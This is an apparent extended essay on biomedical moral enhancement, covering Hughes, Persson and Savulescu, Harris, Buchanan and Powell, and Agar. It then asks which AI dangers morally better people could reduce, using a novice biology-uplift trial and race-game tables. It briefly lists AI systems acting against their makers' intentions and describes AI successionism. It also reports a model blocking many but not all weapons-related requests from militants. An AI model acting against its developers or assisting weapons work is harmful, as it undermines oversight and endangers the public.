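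In a series of essays for his institute, IEET, Hughes discusses the virtues of self-control, caring, intelligence, positivity, fairness and transcendence. By transcendence he means creativity and unusual states of consciousness that bring insight into daily life. The virtues overlap, since people need some intelligence about other minds to understand what others feel, and fairness involves applying intelligence to moral questions and correcting one's own biases. Hughes acknowledges that readers may not be surprised that a transhumanist calls intelligence a virtue, but points out that Aristotle and Buddhist thinkers also recognized intellectual virtues.

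Persson and Savulescu already combine altruism with a sense of justice. Enhancing the virtues on Hughes's longer list would help more with the bomber who believes he is avenging an injustice, since it might also improve his reasoning and self-control. But the science would be much harder. If the virtues depend on one another, researchers would have to understand how several interventions work together, not just whether one drug increases one trait.

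The choice of virtues may also reflect the opinions of whoever draws up the list. Hughes reports that intelligence and the closely related personality trait of openness to experience correlate with political liberalism and weaker religious belief, and that both tend to make people rely less on dogma. A religious conservative could fairly ask whether making people more open would make them better or only bring their views closer to Hughes's. Walker's three virtues are less open to this objection, because most traditions value truthfulness, justice and caring, even if they disagree about what justice requires.

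World Transformed's *Can we program ourselves to be better people?* quotes Hughes imagining "a virtues control panel with sliders". Its user could turn up conscientiousness before a task that needs care, or mark certain words and thoughts for the device to suppress. If a monitor detected that the user had reached the drinking limit he had set himself, it would remove his wish for another drink.

Some transhumanists reject the virtue approach entirely. In IEET's *Transhumanism as the Heir of Ethical Modernism*, Steve Fuller discusses Kant's principle that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it. Virtue theorists take this as a reason to ask less of people, but Fuller thinks people should become able to do what the correct principles demand. For example, if morality required a mother to give a stranger's child the same weight as her own, and no mother could, Fuller's reasoning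 would favour changing the mothers. This goes well beyond copying Abdul, and it requires great confidence in the principles, because a principle that demands something no good person has ever managed may itself be wrong.

### Morphological freedom

Users choose the settings on Hughes's control panel. In FUTURES Podcast's *Moral Enhancement Technologies w/ James Hughes* (2022), he says that people with full control over their brains and bodies would want to try different personalities and find those that work best for them. This fits the transhumanist ideal of morphological freedom, a term Max More introduced in the 1990s for the ability to alter one's bodily form at will through technology. Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, later defended it as a right that follows from the rights to life and liberty, since people can hardly pursue their idea of a good life without control over their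 bodies. He understands it as a negative right, meaning that others may not prevent a person from modifying herself but do not have to pay for it.

Sandberg's right also protects people who do not want to change. A deaf woman may refuse an implant that would let her hear, even if her doctors and family think she would be better off with it. Compulsory moral enhancement would violate the same right, arguably more seriously, because it would alter the motives behind her other choices. She has this right because her body and mind are hers, whether or not she uses it wisely.

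A transhumanist could allow exceptions to morphological freedom. Most defenders of individual rights accept that a government may imprison a violent man to protect others, and someone might argue that a person who could release a deadly virus is a similar case. But most people who refused moral enhancement would not have threatened anyone. To justify compelling them all, a transhumanist would have to hold that morphological freedom gives way to a statistical risk, which would make it a much weaker right than the one More and Sandberg defend.

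Without such exceptions, moral enhancement would be least likely to reach the people who most need it. The right to morphological freedom also covers changes for the worse. If people could adjust how much they care on a control panel, a man planning a massacre might turn his caring down to make the killing easier. Transhumanists who want both morphological freedom and protection from people with the worst moral dispositions therefore have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

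### Cleverer people, merged minds and AI successors

One rival to moral enhancement as a response to AI is human intelligence amplification, which means making people considerably more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on it, defends it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) as a way to reduce the risk that everyone will be killed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least equal to a human's. He argues that making people less intelligent would not make humanity safer, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help, though he admits that this is not a proof. Persson and Savulescu could question the claim that lower intelligence would not make humanity safer, since a less intelligent humanity might never have invented nuclear weapons.

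Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to harm than to help. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. Persson and Savulescu therefore worry about cleverer people, but Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra intelligence is more useful to people trying to do good, because they depend more on difficult ideas. He adds that people who want to build AGI can fail and try again many times, whereas those trying to make it safe may have only one chance.

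The right conclusion depends on what knowledge is missing. Nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably safe, so more intelligence might help a great deal. But a terrorist who wants to modify a virus may also lack knowledge, and more intelligence would help him too.

The proposal rests on a favourable view of human morality. Benson-Tilsen thinks that most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI, and that strong moral majorities usually restrain those who deviate. Greater intelligence would help the majority do this, provided it was widely available and not captured by a minority. He regards wisdom and judgement as difficult cognitive tasks, and thinks that even good values depend on understanding. Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about people who understand the danger but do not care enough to act. Benson-Tilsen's best answer is that if an AI would kill its own makers,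 an engineer who fully understood that risk would have a selfish reason to stop, and would not need to become more altruistic. This answer does not apply if the AI would make its owners rich and harm only other people.

Benson-Tilsen partly follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommends amplifying intelligence on the assumption that somebody has first delayed AGI. Any method that works on embryos, including Walker's, would need such a delay, since the first children would take about two decades to grow up.

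A second proposal is to join human brains to machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, and Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink partly so that brain implants could help people keep up with it. Supporters hope that AI would then extend human minds instead of competing with them. The proposal assumes that human motives are already good enough to direct much greater powers. If Persson and Savulescu are right that these motives are not good enough, merging would be an extreme case of the cognitive enhancement they feared in 2008. If the machine did most of the thinking, it would also be unclear whether the resulting motives still belonged to the person.

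Others believe that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should welcome it. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, describes these "AI successionists" as a small group. To welcome this succession, a person has to think either that the machines would be at least as good as people or that human morality has no special claim to continue.

In *Moral Transhumanism*, Persson and Savulescu propose to make humans more moral, which replacing them with kinder machines would not do. Their view may still seem to support successionism, because if moral goodness matters and belonging to the species does not, there may seem to be no reason to keep the world from machines with better morals. But one can deny that a species has value in itself and still think it terrible to kill or displace its members. Some writers outside the successionist group also value humanity for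 something other than its biology. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as loving humanity for its "capacity to flourish" and not as Homo sapiens.

### Agar's case for staying human

In his book *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argued against Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hughes and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. He opposed radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now humanly possible. He defended what he called species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. For example, finishing a marathon means a great deal to a human runner but might mean nothing to a being that can run as fast as a car. On this view, people have no reason to want to become such a being, however valuable its life may be to it.

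Agar also feared what enhanced beings would do to everyone else. According to Hughes, he thought they would come to see their interests as separate, and that their powers would threaten human autonomy even if they meant well, because people would be ruled in ways they could not understand. In later work, Agar considered the possibility of "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than humans. If such beings were possible, it might be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake, much as many people now accept sacrificing animals to save humans. That is a reason not to create them, even if they would have good character.

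Species-relativism is a serious challenge to the radical version of moral enhancement. A father who, after treatment, loves every child in the world exactly as much as his own may be better by an impartial standard. But love for particular people is among the things humans value most, and they may have no reason to want to be like him. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* goes further and claims that judgements about good and bad outcomes become uncertain, and eventually meaningless, as civilisations depart from present humans. If so, nobody could say that the altered beings were morally better. This claim is probably too strong, since torturing a being that can suffer would presumably be bad whatever its species. It does suggest that confidence in a moral improvement should fall as the improved people become less familiar. Agar's argument is much weaker against the modest version,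 because the kindest people alive still love their own children and enjoy marathons.

Hughes now accepts much of Agar's reasoning but applies it to machines. He sees no sharp boundary between humans and posthumans. For example, a woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, still votes, pays taxes and grieves. He argues that enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, built for profit and opaque even to their makers. He would grant machine minds legal personhood only gradually, as they earn people's trust, and compares this to a conservative immigration policy. He does not believe humans have any cosmic priority over machines, but thinks a morality should centre on the kinds of consciousness that create it.

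Gradual change doesn't fully answer Agar, because each generation might resemble its parents while the last had almost nothing in common with the first. Hughes also weakens his case for trusting enhanced humans when he calls billionaires the hostile posthumans of today, whose wealth gives them superhuman powers and who already see their interests as separate. If having ordinary human bodies and families has not made billionaires loyal to everyone else, shared biology is a poor guarantee of good behaviour, and motives and the distribution of power matter more. Hughes himself makes widening the moral circle depend on whether newcomers are prepared to live with others in rough equality and under moral codes that each side can understand.

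### Religious and African objections

In *Reflections on Moral Enhancement*, Rakić and Hughes (2015) say that opponents of biomedical enhancement usually think people should not interfere with what God has ordained or nature has given. In this simple form, the objection would also apply to vaccines. A deeper religious worry is about where people place their hope. *An Innate Despair* accepts that everyone feels dissatisfied with human limits, but asks whether transhumanists' confidence in biotechnology expresses real hope or hides despair.

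A theist can develop this into an objection to moral enhancement. On many religious views, being good partly means responding freely to God, and people cannot be good without God's help. A drug that made a woman kinder would not give her a relationship with God, and it might persuade her that she did not need one. This is a strong argument against expecting technology to bring salvation. It is weaker against the drug itself, because a good upbringing cannot supply a relationship with God either, and believers do not usually reject a good upbringing for that reason. Some theologians think there is a strong initial case for moral enhancement.

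Another objection comes from African philosophers who treat personhood as an achievement. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that human beings are not born as persons in the full sense but become persons by taking on obligations within a community, and that they can fail at this. Amara Esther Chimakonam and others have brought African ideas of personhood to the debate about transhumanism. On Menkiti's view, a man who left a clinic more altruistic would not yet be more of a person, because he would not yet have kept a promise, cared for a relative or earned anyone's trust. If people become persons partly through others, it also seems wrong to start, as morphological freedom does, with an individual choosing what to be.

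This objection works against the idea that a treatment could replace moral growth. It mostly doesn't apply to Walker's proposal, because he expects genes only to make virtue easier to learn, and the child would still have to learn it among other people. A defender of moral enhancement might even appeal to Menkiti's conception in some cases. If uncontrollable aggression kept a man from taking part in his community, a drug that reduced it could help him become a person in Menkiti's sense.

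### The case without transhumanism

Someone who rejects transhumanism would give up the claim that it does not matter whether people remain biologically human, and Fuller's wish to redesign people to fit demanding principles. They could still accept the argument from dangerous technology, because none of its premises involves leaving the human species. They could also accept Douglas's claim that Smith may take his pill, and the modest aim of making more people as good as the best people now alive. Hughes's point that virtues should balance one another comes from much older ethical traditions and does not depend on transhumanism either.

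Walker's comparison with upbringing only partly succeeds, since he assumes that using biotechnology to enhance people in other ways is permissible. He also argues that people who deny this, and think it best to leave human biology alone, might still prefer that virtue be enhanced too if they cannot stop others from enhancing intelligence. This is a reasonable argument for people who expect such enhancement to happen anyway, provided that those who became more intelligent also became more virtuous. If the two enhancements went to different people, the danger from clever people with bad motives would remain.

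Rejecting transhumanism, including its idea of morphological freedom, would not make compulsion much easier to defend. A patient's right to refuse medical treatment does not depend on transhumanism, and many people who have never heard of More or Sandberg would appeal to it if a government ordered them to take a moral drug.

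## The case for better reasoning and institutions instead

Someone who would refuse a moral drug may still agree that people need to become morally better, as John Harris, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell do. They think that argument, education, law and institutions have already made people behave better and can do so again, and they doubt that anyone will soon find a very effective biomedical method. Buchanan and Powell would still keep biomedical methods as one tool among many, and Harris says he would welcome an intervention that reliably did only good.

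### Harris on knowing and doing good

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) holds that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement. Parents teach their children not to hurt others and to imagine being treated as they treat others. Adults learn some of this by reading widely. Harris also wants people to understand cause and effect better, so that they see how letting something happen can shape the world as much as doing it. If he is right, explanation alone could correct people's weak sense of responsibility for omissions, one of the faults that Persson and Savulescu describe.

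Harris's main example is racism. Persson and Savulescu had cited research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet. Harris replies that if everyone does this and only a minority are virulent racists, the mechanism cannot be very powerful. He adds that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism over the past hundred years, and he expects them to keep working. He thinks people need not lose all their prejudices, provided they recognise them, are ashamed of them and do not act on them.

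Reasons can also be more precise than drugs. Harris, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, argues that some strong aversions are part of morality. A woman ought to feel a strong aversion to a man who tortures her brother, for example. If she were also averse to people of another race, a drug meant to weaken that aversion might weaken both, whereas a good argument could persuade her that only her aversion to the torturer is justified. Persson and Savulescu agree that anger is sometimes necessary, and expect a sense of justice to keep it in proportion. But people disagree about what justice requires, so she would still need a good argument to see which aversion is justified.

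Better reasoning would also help with incompetence, which Harris fears as much as wickedness. More alert pilots and emergency doctors would save lives immediately. If society waited for a safe moral drug instead, people would keep dying from causes that faster science might have eliminated.

Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is good does not make anyone do it, and Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. For example, a man who is sexually attracted to children may fully understand why he must never act on it. Hormonal drugs that lower his sex drive reduce the risk that he will, and Persson and Savulescu say no cognitive enhancement works as well. Reason without sympathy can also serve self-interest, as when a fraudster gets better at predicting what people will believe. In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral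 enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) mention psychopaths, who seem unable to show much concern even when they face the most vivid depiction of another person's suffering. Greater intelligence alone would not give them a reason to care.

This reply is a stronger objection to cognitive enhancement than to upbringing. A good upbringing gives a child habits of respect and consideration as well as information, and Harris recommends both. The two sides are also closer than they sound. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discusses the difference between improving people's morality and simply making them more motivated to be moral. The bomber who believes he is avenging an injustice needs better reasoning rather than stronger motivation, while the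 man attracted to children already has the right principles and needs help to live by them. Douglas makes a similar point in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, arguing that people who have the capacity to be moral may still need help against temptation. Harris also objects that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, but this has no bearing on how much reasoning can achieve.

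### Buchanan and Powell on changed conditions

Persson and Savulescu treat the modest results of 2,500 years of moral teaching as evidence that education is too weak. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue instead that moral reasoning has little effect on a society until the right conditions and institutions exist, and that this is why most moral progress happened in roughly the last 250 years. They think people become more inclusive once outsiders no longer seem threatening, and they count infectious disease and scarcity among the less obvious signs of danger.

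Several changes have helped remove these signs. States reduced killing and theft by claiming a monopoly on violence, the rule of law allowed people to settle disputes peacefully, and markets rewarded cooperation with strangers. Buchanan and Powell want governments to continue this process by making people physically and economically secure, spreading democracy, and countering propaganda that portrays other groups as a threat. They also recommend sanitation and vaccination, because experiments suggest that signs of disease make people more xenophobic, although they admit that nobody yet knows exactly how this response works. Vaccination is biomedical, but it works by giving children less to fear, without altering their moral capacities.

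Institutions can also improve behaviour without changing motives. If strangers choose among the applicants for a job, a manager who favours his cousin cannot give it to her. Liability laws give companies a reason to think about harm they might cause years from now, which counteracts the bias towards the near future. Persson and Savulescu object that the threat of punishment uses selfish motives and makes nobody more altruistic. They also deny that Americans became fundamentally better people in the century it took to civilise the Wild West. That is probably true, but gunfights became less common, and a similar change in behaviour may be enough if the aim is to avert a catastrophe.

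Buchanan and Powell think that Persson and Savulescu have partly misdiagnosed the problem of climate change. They argue that much of the political opposition to climate measures in the United States comes from false beliefs about the evidence, often held by people who see scientists as a threat to their community. No pill could change which experts a person trusts. This argument is convincing about people who deny that human activity is warming the climate, but less so about people who accept the science and still vote against paying more for petrol.

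Persson and Savulescu's more serious objection is that an absence of hostility is not the same as moral concern. Two neighbouring countries that stop fearing each other and begin to trade may still regard each other's citizens only as useful customers. A country with nothing to sell would gain little from this attitude, and future people would gain nothing, because nobody can trade with them. Buchanan and Powell strengthen the objection by writing that favouritism towards one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility to outsiders does. They reply that people can also reflect on their norms and revise them, and that security allows them to do so across a whole society. Persson and Savulescu do not see why reflection should take people beyond mutually profitable cooperation.

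Buchanan and Powell themselves call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that may erode if hardship returns. This is a weakness in a protection against catastrophe, since a famine or an epidemic would bring back the signs of threat that make people hostile. Persson and Savulescu suggest that biomedical means might one day raise the level of threat needed to trigger this hostility. That would be a useful supplement if anyone could do it, but Buchanan and Powell can point to courts and human rights laws that already exist.

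### Abolition as a test case

The British abolition of slavery is a good test of whether moral concern can extend beyond profitable cooperation without biomedical help. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The enslaved people had no vote in Britain, and most British people had no family or friends among them. Buchanan and Powell stress that abolition was costly to Britain. They cite it against the suggestion that people only profess wider moral concern and still act on the narrow concern that evolution gave them.

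The case also counts against Persson and Savulescu's argument that good laws must wait until voters become more altruistic. Campaigners used pamphlets, petitions and sermons to persuade enough people to support a costly law on behalf of strangers. But Parliament also had to buy off the slave owners, paying them £20 million in compensation and giving nothing to the people they had enslaved.

A defender of moral enhancement can reply that this progress was slower and less complete than Buchanan and Powell suppose. A generation passed between the two British laws. The United States ended slavery only through a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and some forms of slavery still exist. A safe technology that helped slaveholders see the people they enslaved as equals might have brought abolition sooner and without the war. Flexible moral dispositions may still take many years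 and lives to change by traditional means, so their flexibility does not show that biomedical means are unnecessary.

Buchanan and Powell expect uneven results, because they think inclusive morality is recent and needs unusually good conditions. The imagined technology would also have had to be taken by slaveholders, who had strong reasons to refuse and who controlled the government in the American South. If they had owned it, they might well have used it to make enslaved people more obedient.

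Improving reasoning and institutions takes time, which remains a real weakness of this approach. Abolition could proceed by partial successes over several decades, and an early defeat in Parliament did not prevent a later victory. If a single failure could kill hundreds of millions of people, reformers might not get a second attempt. Spreading democracy to prevent wars has the same problem. Buchanan and Powell report that developed democracies almost never fight one another, but one dictatorship with a sufficiently destructive weapon could cause a catastrophe. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also showed how many people can die when outsiders try to impose democracy.

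Abolition is also an imperfect model for protecting future generations. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of what their owners had done to them, which made their suffering hard to ignore. People who do not yet exist cannot do any of this. Buchanan and Powell are encouraged that so many people now accept duties to future generations, since those generations can neither reward nor punish anyone alive today. But there is much less evidence that people will make sacrifices for future generations than that they did so to end slavery.

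### Politics, technology and human nature

Another objection is that Persson and Savulescu blame biology for the results of political choices. Suppose a government builds suburbs without buses or trains, so the residents drive everywhere. Blaming the pollution on a psychology inherited from small groups of early humans would overlook the people who decided what to build, and a drug meant to improve the residents' morals would not give them another way to travel. Persson and Savulescu can reply that voters elected the government, perhaps for selfish reasons. That is a fair point where voters had a real choice, but companies and rich donors also influence what governments build, and we can learn little about the extent of their influence from the average voter's character.

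History gives some reason to be wary of biological explanations for political problems. Buchanan and Powell compare Persson and Savulescu with the "reform eugenicists" of Scandinavia, who doubted that a generous welfare state could last unless people with desirable social traits had more children, or people with undesirable ones had fewer. The Scandinavian welfare states have outlasted their eugenic policies by decades. Buchanan and Powell make clear that Persson and Savulescu do not share the eugenicists' scientific mistakes or think that some groups are morally inferior to others. The similarity is the belief that a humane society needs better biology, and that an emergency may justify coercion to get it.

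Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, makes a related criticism using the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Persson and Savulescu treat technology as a set of tools that people use well or badly, which Coyne thinks makes the environmental crisis look simpler than it is. A shopper does much of her harm far away, in factories and landfill sites she never sees, by living an ordinary life in a society that depends on them. Nuclear weapons are also more than tools, since how likely they are to be used depends partly on the military systems around them. Jonas thought that a centrally planned economy would have kept technology advancing even without the Cold War, because planning needs good communications and infrastructure.

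If Coyne is right, making people kinder may do little while the systems around them stay the same, because even a kind shopper has to buy food. Motives would still matter, since people maintain these systems and could change them, and kinder people might try harder to do so. But the improvement would have to work through politics before it reduced much pollution. According to Coyne, the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon has used Jonas to support the other side, arguing that Jonas's theory of responsibility can justify a state programme of moral enhancement. Coyne replies that Jonas's essays on bioethics rule this out.

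### Disagreement about what is morally better

Anyone who wants to improve people morally must decide what would count as an improvement. Some cultural relativists believe that nobody can decide this across cultures, because each culture has its own standard and there is no common one. The survey *Moral progress* reports that most philosophers reject this view and accept that moral progress is possible in principle. Deciding what counts as an improvement is still difficult in practice, because people who believe in a common standard disagree about what it requires.

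The philosopher David DeGrazia proposes relying on an overlapping consensus, meaning the points that reasonable moral views share, even if for different reasons. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Christian can all agree that a man who enjoys cruelty would be better if he stopped enjoying it. The utilitarian objects to the suffering, the Kantian to the lack of respect, and the Christian to the lack of love. The approach resembles Douglas's search for emotions that are bad on any plausible view, and it allows some moral improvement without first settling which moral theory is correct.

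But the consensus is strongest about extreme cases, and the argument from dangerous technology depends on agreement about ordinary people. Few would defend sadism, but many decent people think they may spend more on their own children than on strangers, or that failing to prevent a death is less bad than causing one. Persson and Savulescu think the second view is mistaken and want people to be less partial. A programme based on their views would therefore go well beyond the consensus, while one that stayed within it might treat some violent offenders but do little about climate change.

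Agreeing that a trait is good does not settle how much of it people should have. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, Agar accepts that a treatment giving everyone the moral psychology of an environmentalist such as Rachel Carson is a coherent idea, but he worries about how real treatments would work. He thinks that no pill is likely to improve moral judgements directly, and that biomedical attempts to improve moral motivation significantly will almost inevitably make people morally worse by causing "unbalanced excesses" in their moral thinking. For example, if a drug increased a doctor's sympathy and nothing else, she might give her only free bed to the patient weeping in front of her instead of a sicker patient whose name is on a list.

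Upbringing can also produce imbalances, for example when a father is too strict. But a child hears other opinions from friends and teachers and can argue back, which tends to correct the worst excesses. A drug has no such built-in correction, so doctors would have to provide it. Hughes's proposal to enhance several virtues together is one attempt to do so.

Agar's warning about significant improvements has less force when a person starts with a severe deficit. If a man feels almost no sympathy for anyone, giving him an ordinary amount would make his moral thinking more balanced. Both the risk of imbalance and the limits of consensus therefore favour treating a few people with severe problems over trying to improve the whole population.

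### Imperfect people in charge

Even if people agreed on the aim of moral enhancement, the bootstrapping problem would remain, because the people in charge would have moral faults themselves and may find them hard to see. A committee biased towards its own country might sincerely regard loyalty as the most important virtue and choose a drug that strengthens it. A government that wanted obedient citizens could call obedience moral maturity.

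Harris, Buchanan and Powell face a version of the same problem, since imperfect people also write laws and school curricula. But people who suffer under a bad law can usually recognise that it is bad and campaign against it, whereas a bad enhancement might change the motives that would have led them to object.

One possible answer is to proceed in small, reversible steps. Researchers would give volunteers a low dose of the treatment, compare them with people who had not taken it, and stop if the volunteers behaved worse. If the treatment worked, slightly morally better people would choose the next step. Researchers test most new medicines this way, and it would catch many mistakes.

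A drug that made people more trusting might also make them trust the researchers more and accept the next dose too readily. After several steps, they could end up with a character that nobody would have chosen at the start. A drug may wear off, but the person taking it may no longer want to stop. A genetic change made before birth would be even harder to undo. Researchers could reduce these risks by deciding in advance what would count as failure and having people who had not taken the drug judge the results.

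But these precautions take time, and urgency is the main reason Persson and Savulescu give for pursuing biomedical enhancement. A careful trial might have to follow people for years to see how they treated their families, colleagues and enemies. Buchanan and Powell point out that rapid, very large-scale enhancement would also need unified political will across countries and powerful means of enforcement, and the governments that supplied these would be no more moral than the present ones. Gradual steps are a good safeguard for voluntary treatments that affect a few people, but a fast worldwide programme could not take them.

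### What the dispute depends on

The right response to danger from AI depends largely on its cause. Engineers who sincerely want to make a system safe but misunderstand it need the better reasoning Harris advocates more than they need sympathy. If a company believes its system is unsafe but releases it because a competitor is about to do the same, stricter laws or better motives might prevent the harm.

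People who agree about this may still disagree about whose motives matter. The relevant group might be a few hundred executives and engineers, every voter, or everyone able to misuse a powerful system. A larger group will include more people who refuse enhancement, which makes the question of whether anyone may compel them more pressing. All of this assumes that some drug, genetic change or AI system can make people morally better. If none can, the only options left are different kinds of education and institutions.

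## Which dangers from AI could morally better people prevent?

In their original argument, Persson and Savulescu mention AI only as another technology that could put destructive power into many hands. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since expressed a similar worry about AI. Quartz reports that he wrote in January 2026 that it is unclear whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". But he was writing about systems, while Persson and Savulescu want to change people.

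Morally better people can prevent a danger only to the extent that bad or weak motives cause it. At least four dangers from AI need separate treatment. Individuals or small groups could use it to attack others, developers and states could neglect safety while racing to develop it, a few people could use it to seize power, and AI systems could act against their makers' intentions. One way to judge how much motives matter is to imagine that everyone means well and ask how much of each danger would remain.

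### Misuse by individuals and small groups

A deliberate attack is the danger closest to the original argument. An AI system might give a man who wants to start an epidemic the skill he lacks. Whether he attacks then depends mostly on his own motives. Stronger sympathy for his victims might stop him, but a stronger sense of justice might not if he thinks they deserve to die. If everyone meant well, only accidents would remain. For example, a student might follow an AI system's advice on growing a virus for a harmless experiment and accidentally let it escape.

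How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps untrained people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

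Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This was the main measure, and chance could easily explain the difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

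The trial counts against the claim that AI had already put biological weapons within almost anyone's reach by the summer of 2025, but it does not prove that AI is useless to an attacker. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also worked on separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the materials and carry out the whole process. AI might or might not help with those steps. The trial is weak evidence about skilled attackers and present models, because a trained biologist would be better than a novice at noticing when a model was wrong, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

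According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, militants in Yemen who were already building weapons used Anthropic's model Claude while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all of them, and the militants failed to develop the weapons. They presumably thought their cause was just, and they seem very unlikely to volunteer for a moral drug.

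But developers' motives matter too, because developers decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether to release a model before those safeguards work. An executive who cared more about strangers might spend more and wait longer, which would hinder attackers whom no enhancement programme could reach.

In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) point out that a terrorist can hide and move a small biological laboratory much more easily than a nuclear site. Preventing attacks therefore seems to require drastic surveillance, which could lead to a totalitarian state. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as a way to avoid both the attacks and the totalitarian state. But attackers would be unlikely to volunteer, so a government would have as much reason as before to watch everyone who hadn't volunteered.

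### Developers and states in a race

Two developers may each want to build AI safely and still hurry because the other is hurrying. Such a race depends on the motives of far fewer people than misuse does. They are mainly executives, investors and senior engineers at a handful of companies, and the politicians who regulate them. Three events in 2026 give some idea of what those people want.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.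 A personal post from inside the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control how fast AI takes over AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that slowing down would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

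In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He proposed that each company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

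These people seem to care about the danger already and to lack only assurance that their rivals will slow down too. They may instead care too little, since people can exaggerate their concern in public, and a company that cared enough might slow down whatever its rivals did. Whether moral enhancement would help depends on which explanation is right, as two simple games illustrate.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each earns 6. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 9, leaving the other with 3. Each developer that races also imposes an expected harm of 8 on the public. A selfish developer ignores this harm, while an altruistic one subtracts half of the total from its own earnings. These are the results for Alder:

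| Alder's choice | Selfish, if Birch slows | Selfish, if Birch races | Altruistic, if Birch slows | Altruistic, if Birch races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 6 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| Alder races | 9 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

A selfish Alder does better by racing, earning 9 rather than 6 if Birch slows and 6 rather than 3 if Birch races. The same is true of a selfish Birch, so both race. Each earns 6, the same as if both had slowed, and the public suffers a harm of 16. An altruistic Alder does better by slowing, scoring 6 rather than 5 if Birch slows and −1 rather than −2 if Birch races, so it needs no assurance about what Birch will do. Greater altruism solves this problem completely if each developer counts more than three-eighths of the harm it causes.

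Now suppose both developers are already perfectly altruistic, so they care only about the outcome for the world. If both slow down, the outcome is worth 10. If only one slows down, the other gains a lead with no careful rival to influence it, and the outcome is worth 0. If both race, they stay close enough to copy each other's safety measures, and the outcome is worth 5.

| Alder's choice | Value to the world if Birch slows | Value to the world if Birch races |
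|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 10 | 0 |
| Alder races | 0 | 5 |

Economists call this an assurance game. Alder should slow if Birch slows, but race if Birch races. More altruism wouldn't change this, because if Alder cared twice as much about the world, every number in the table would double and its best choices would stay the same. Alder's decision depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to slow, so evidence about Birch's plans could change it. If *p* is that probability, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 5(1 − *p*), so Alder should slow only if *p* is greater than one-third.

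Anthropic's current policy fits the assurance game better. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying its most capable models if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and if its own protections are not yet as good. A selfish Alder, by contrast, would race even if it were certain that Birch would slow. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the condition holds, so it would lack the same assurance as Alder in the assurance game.

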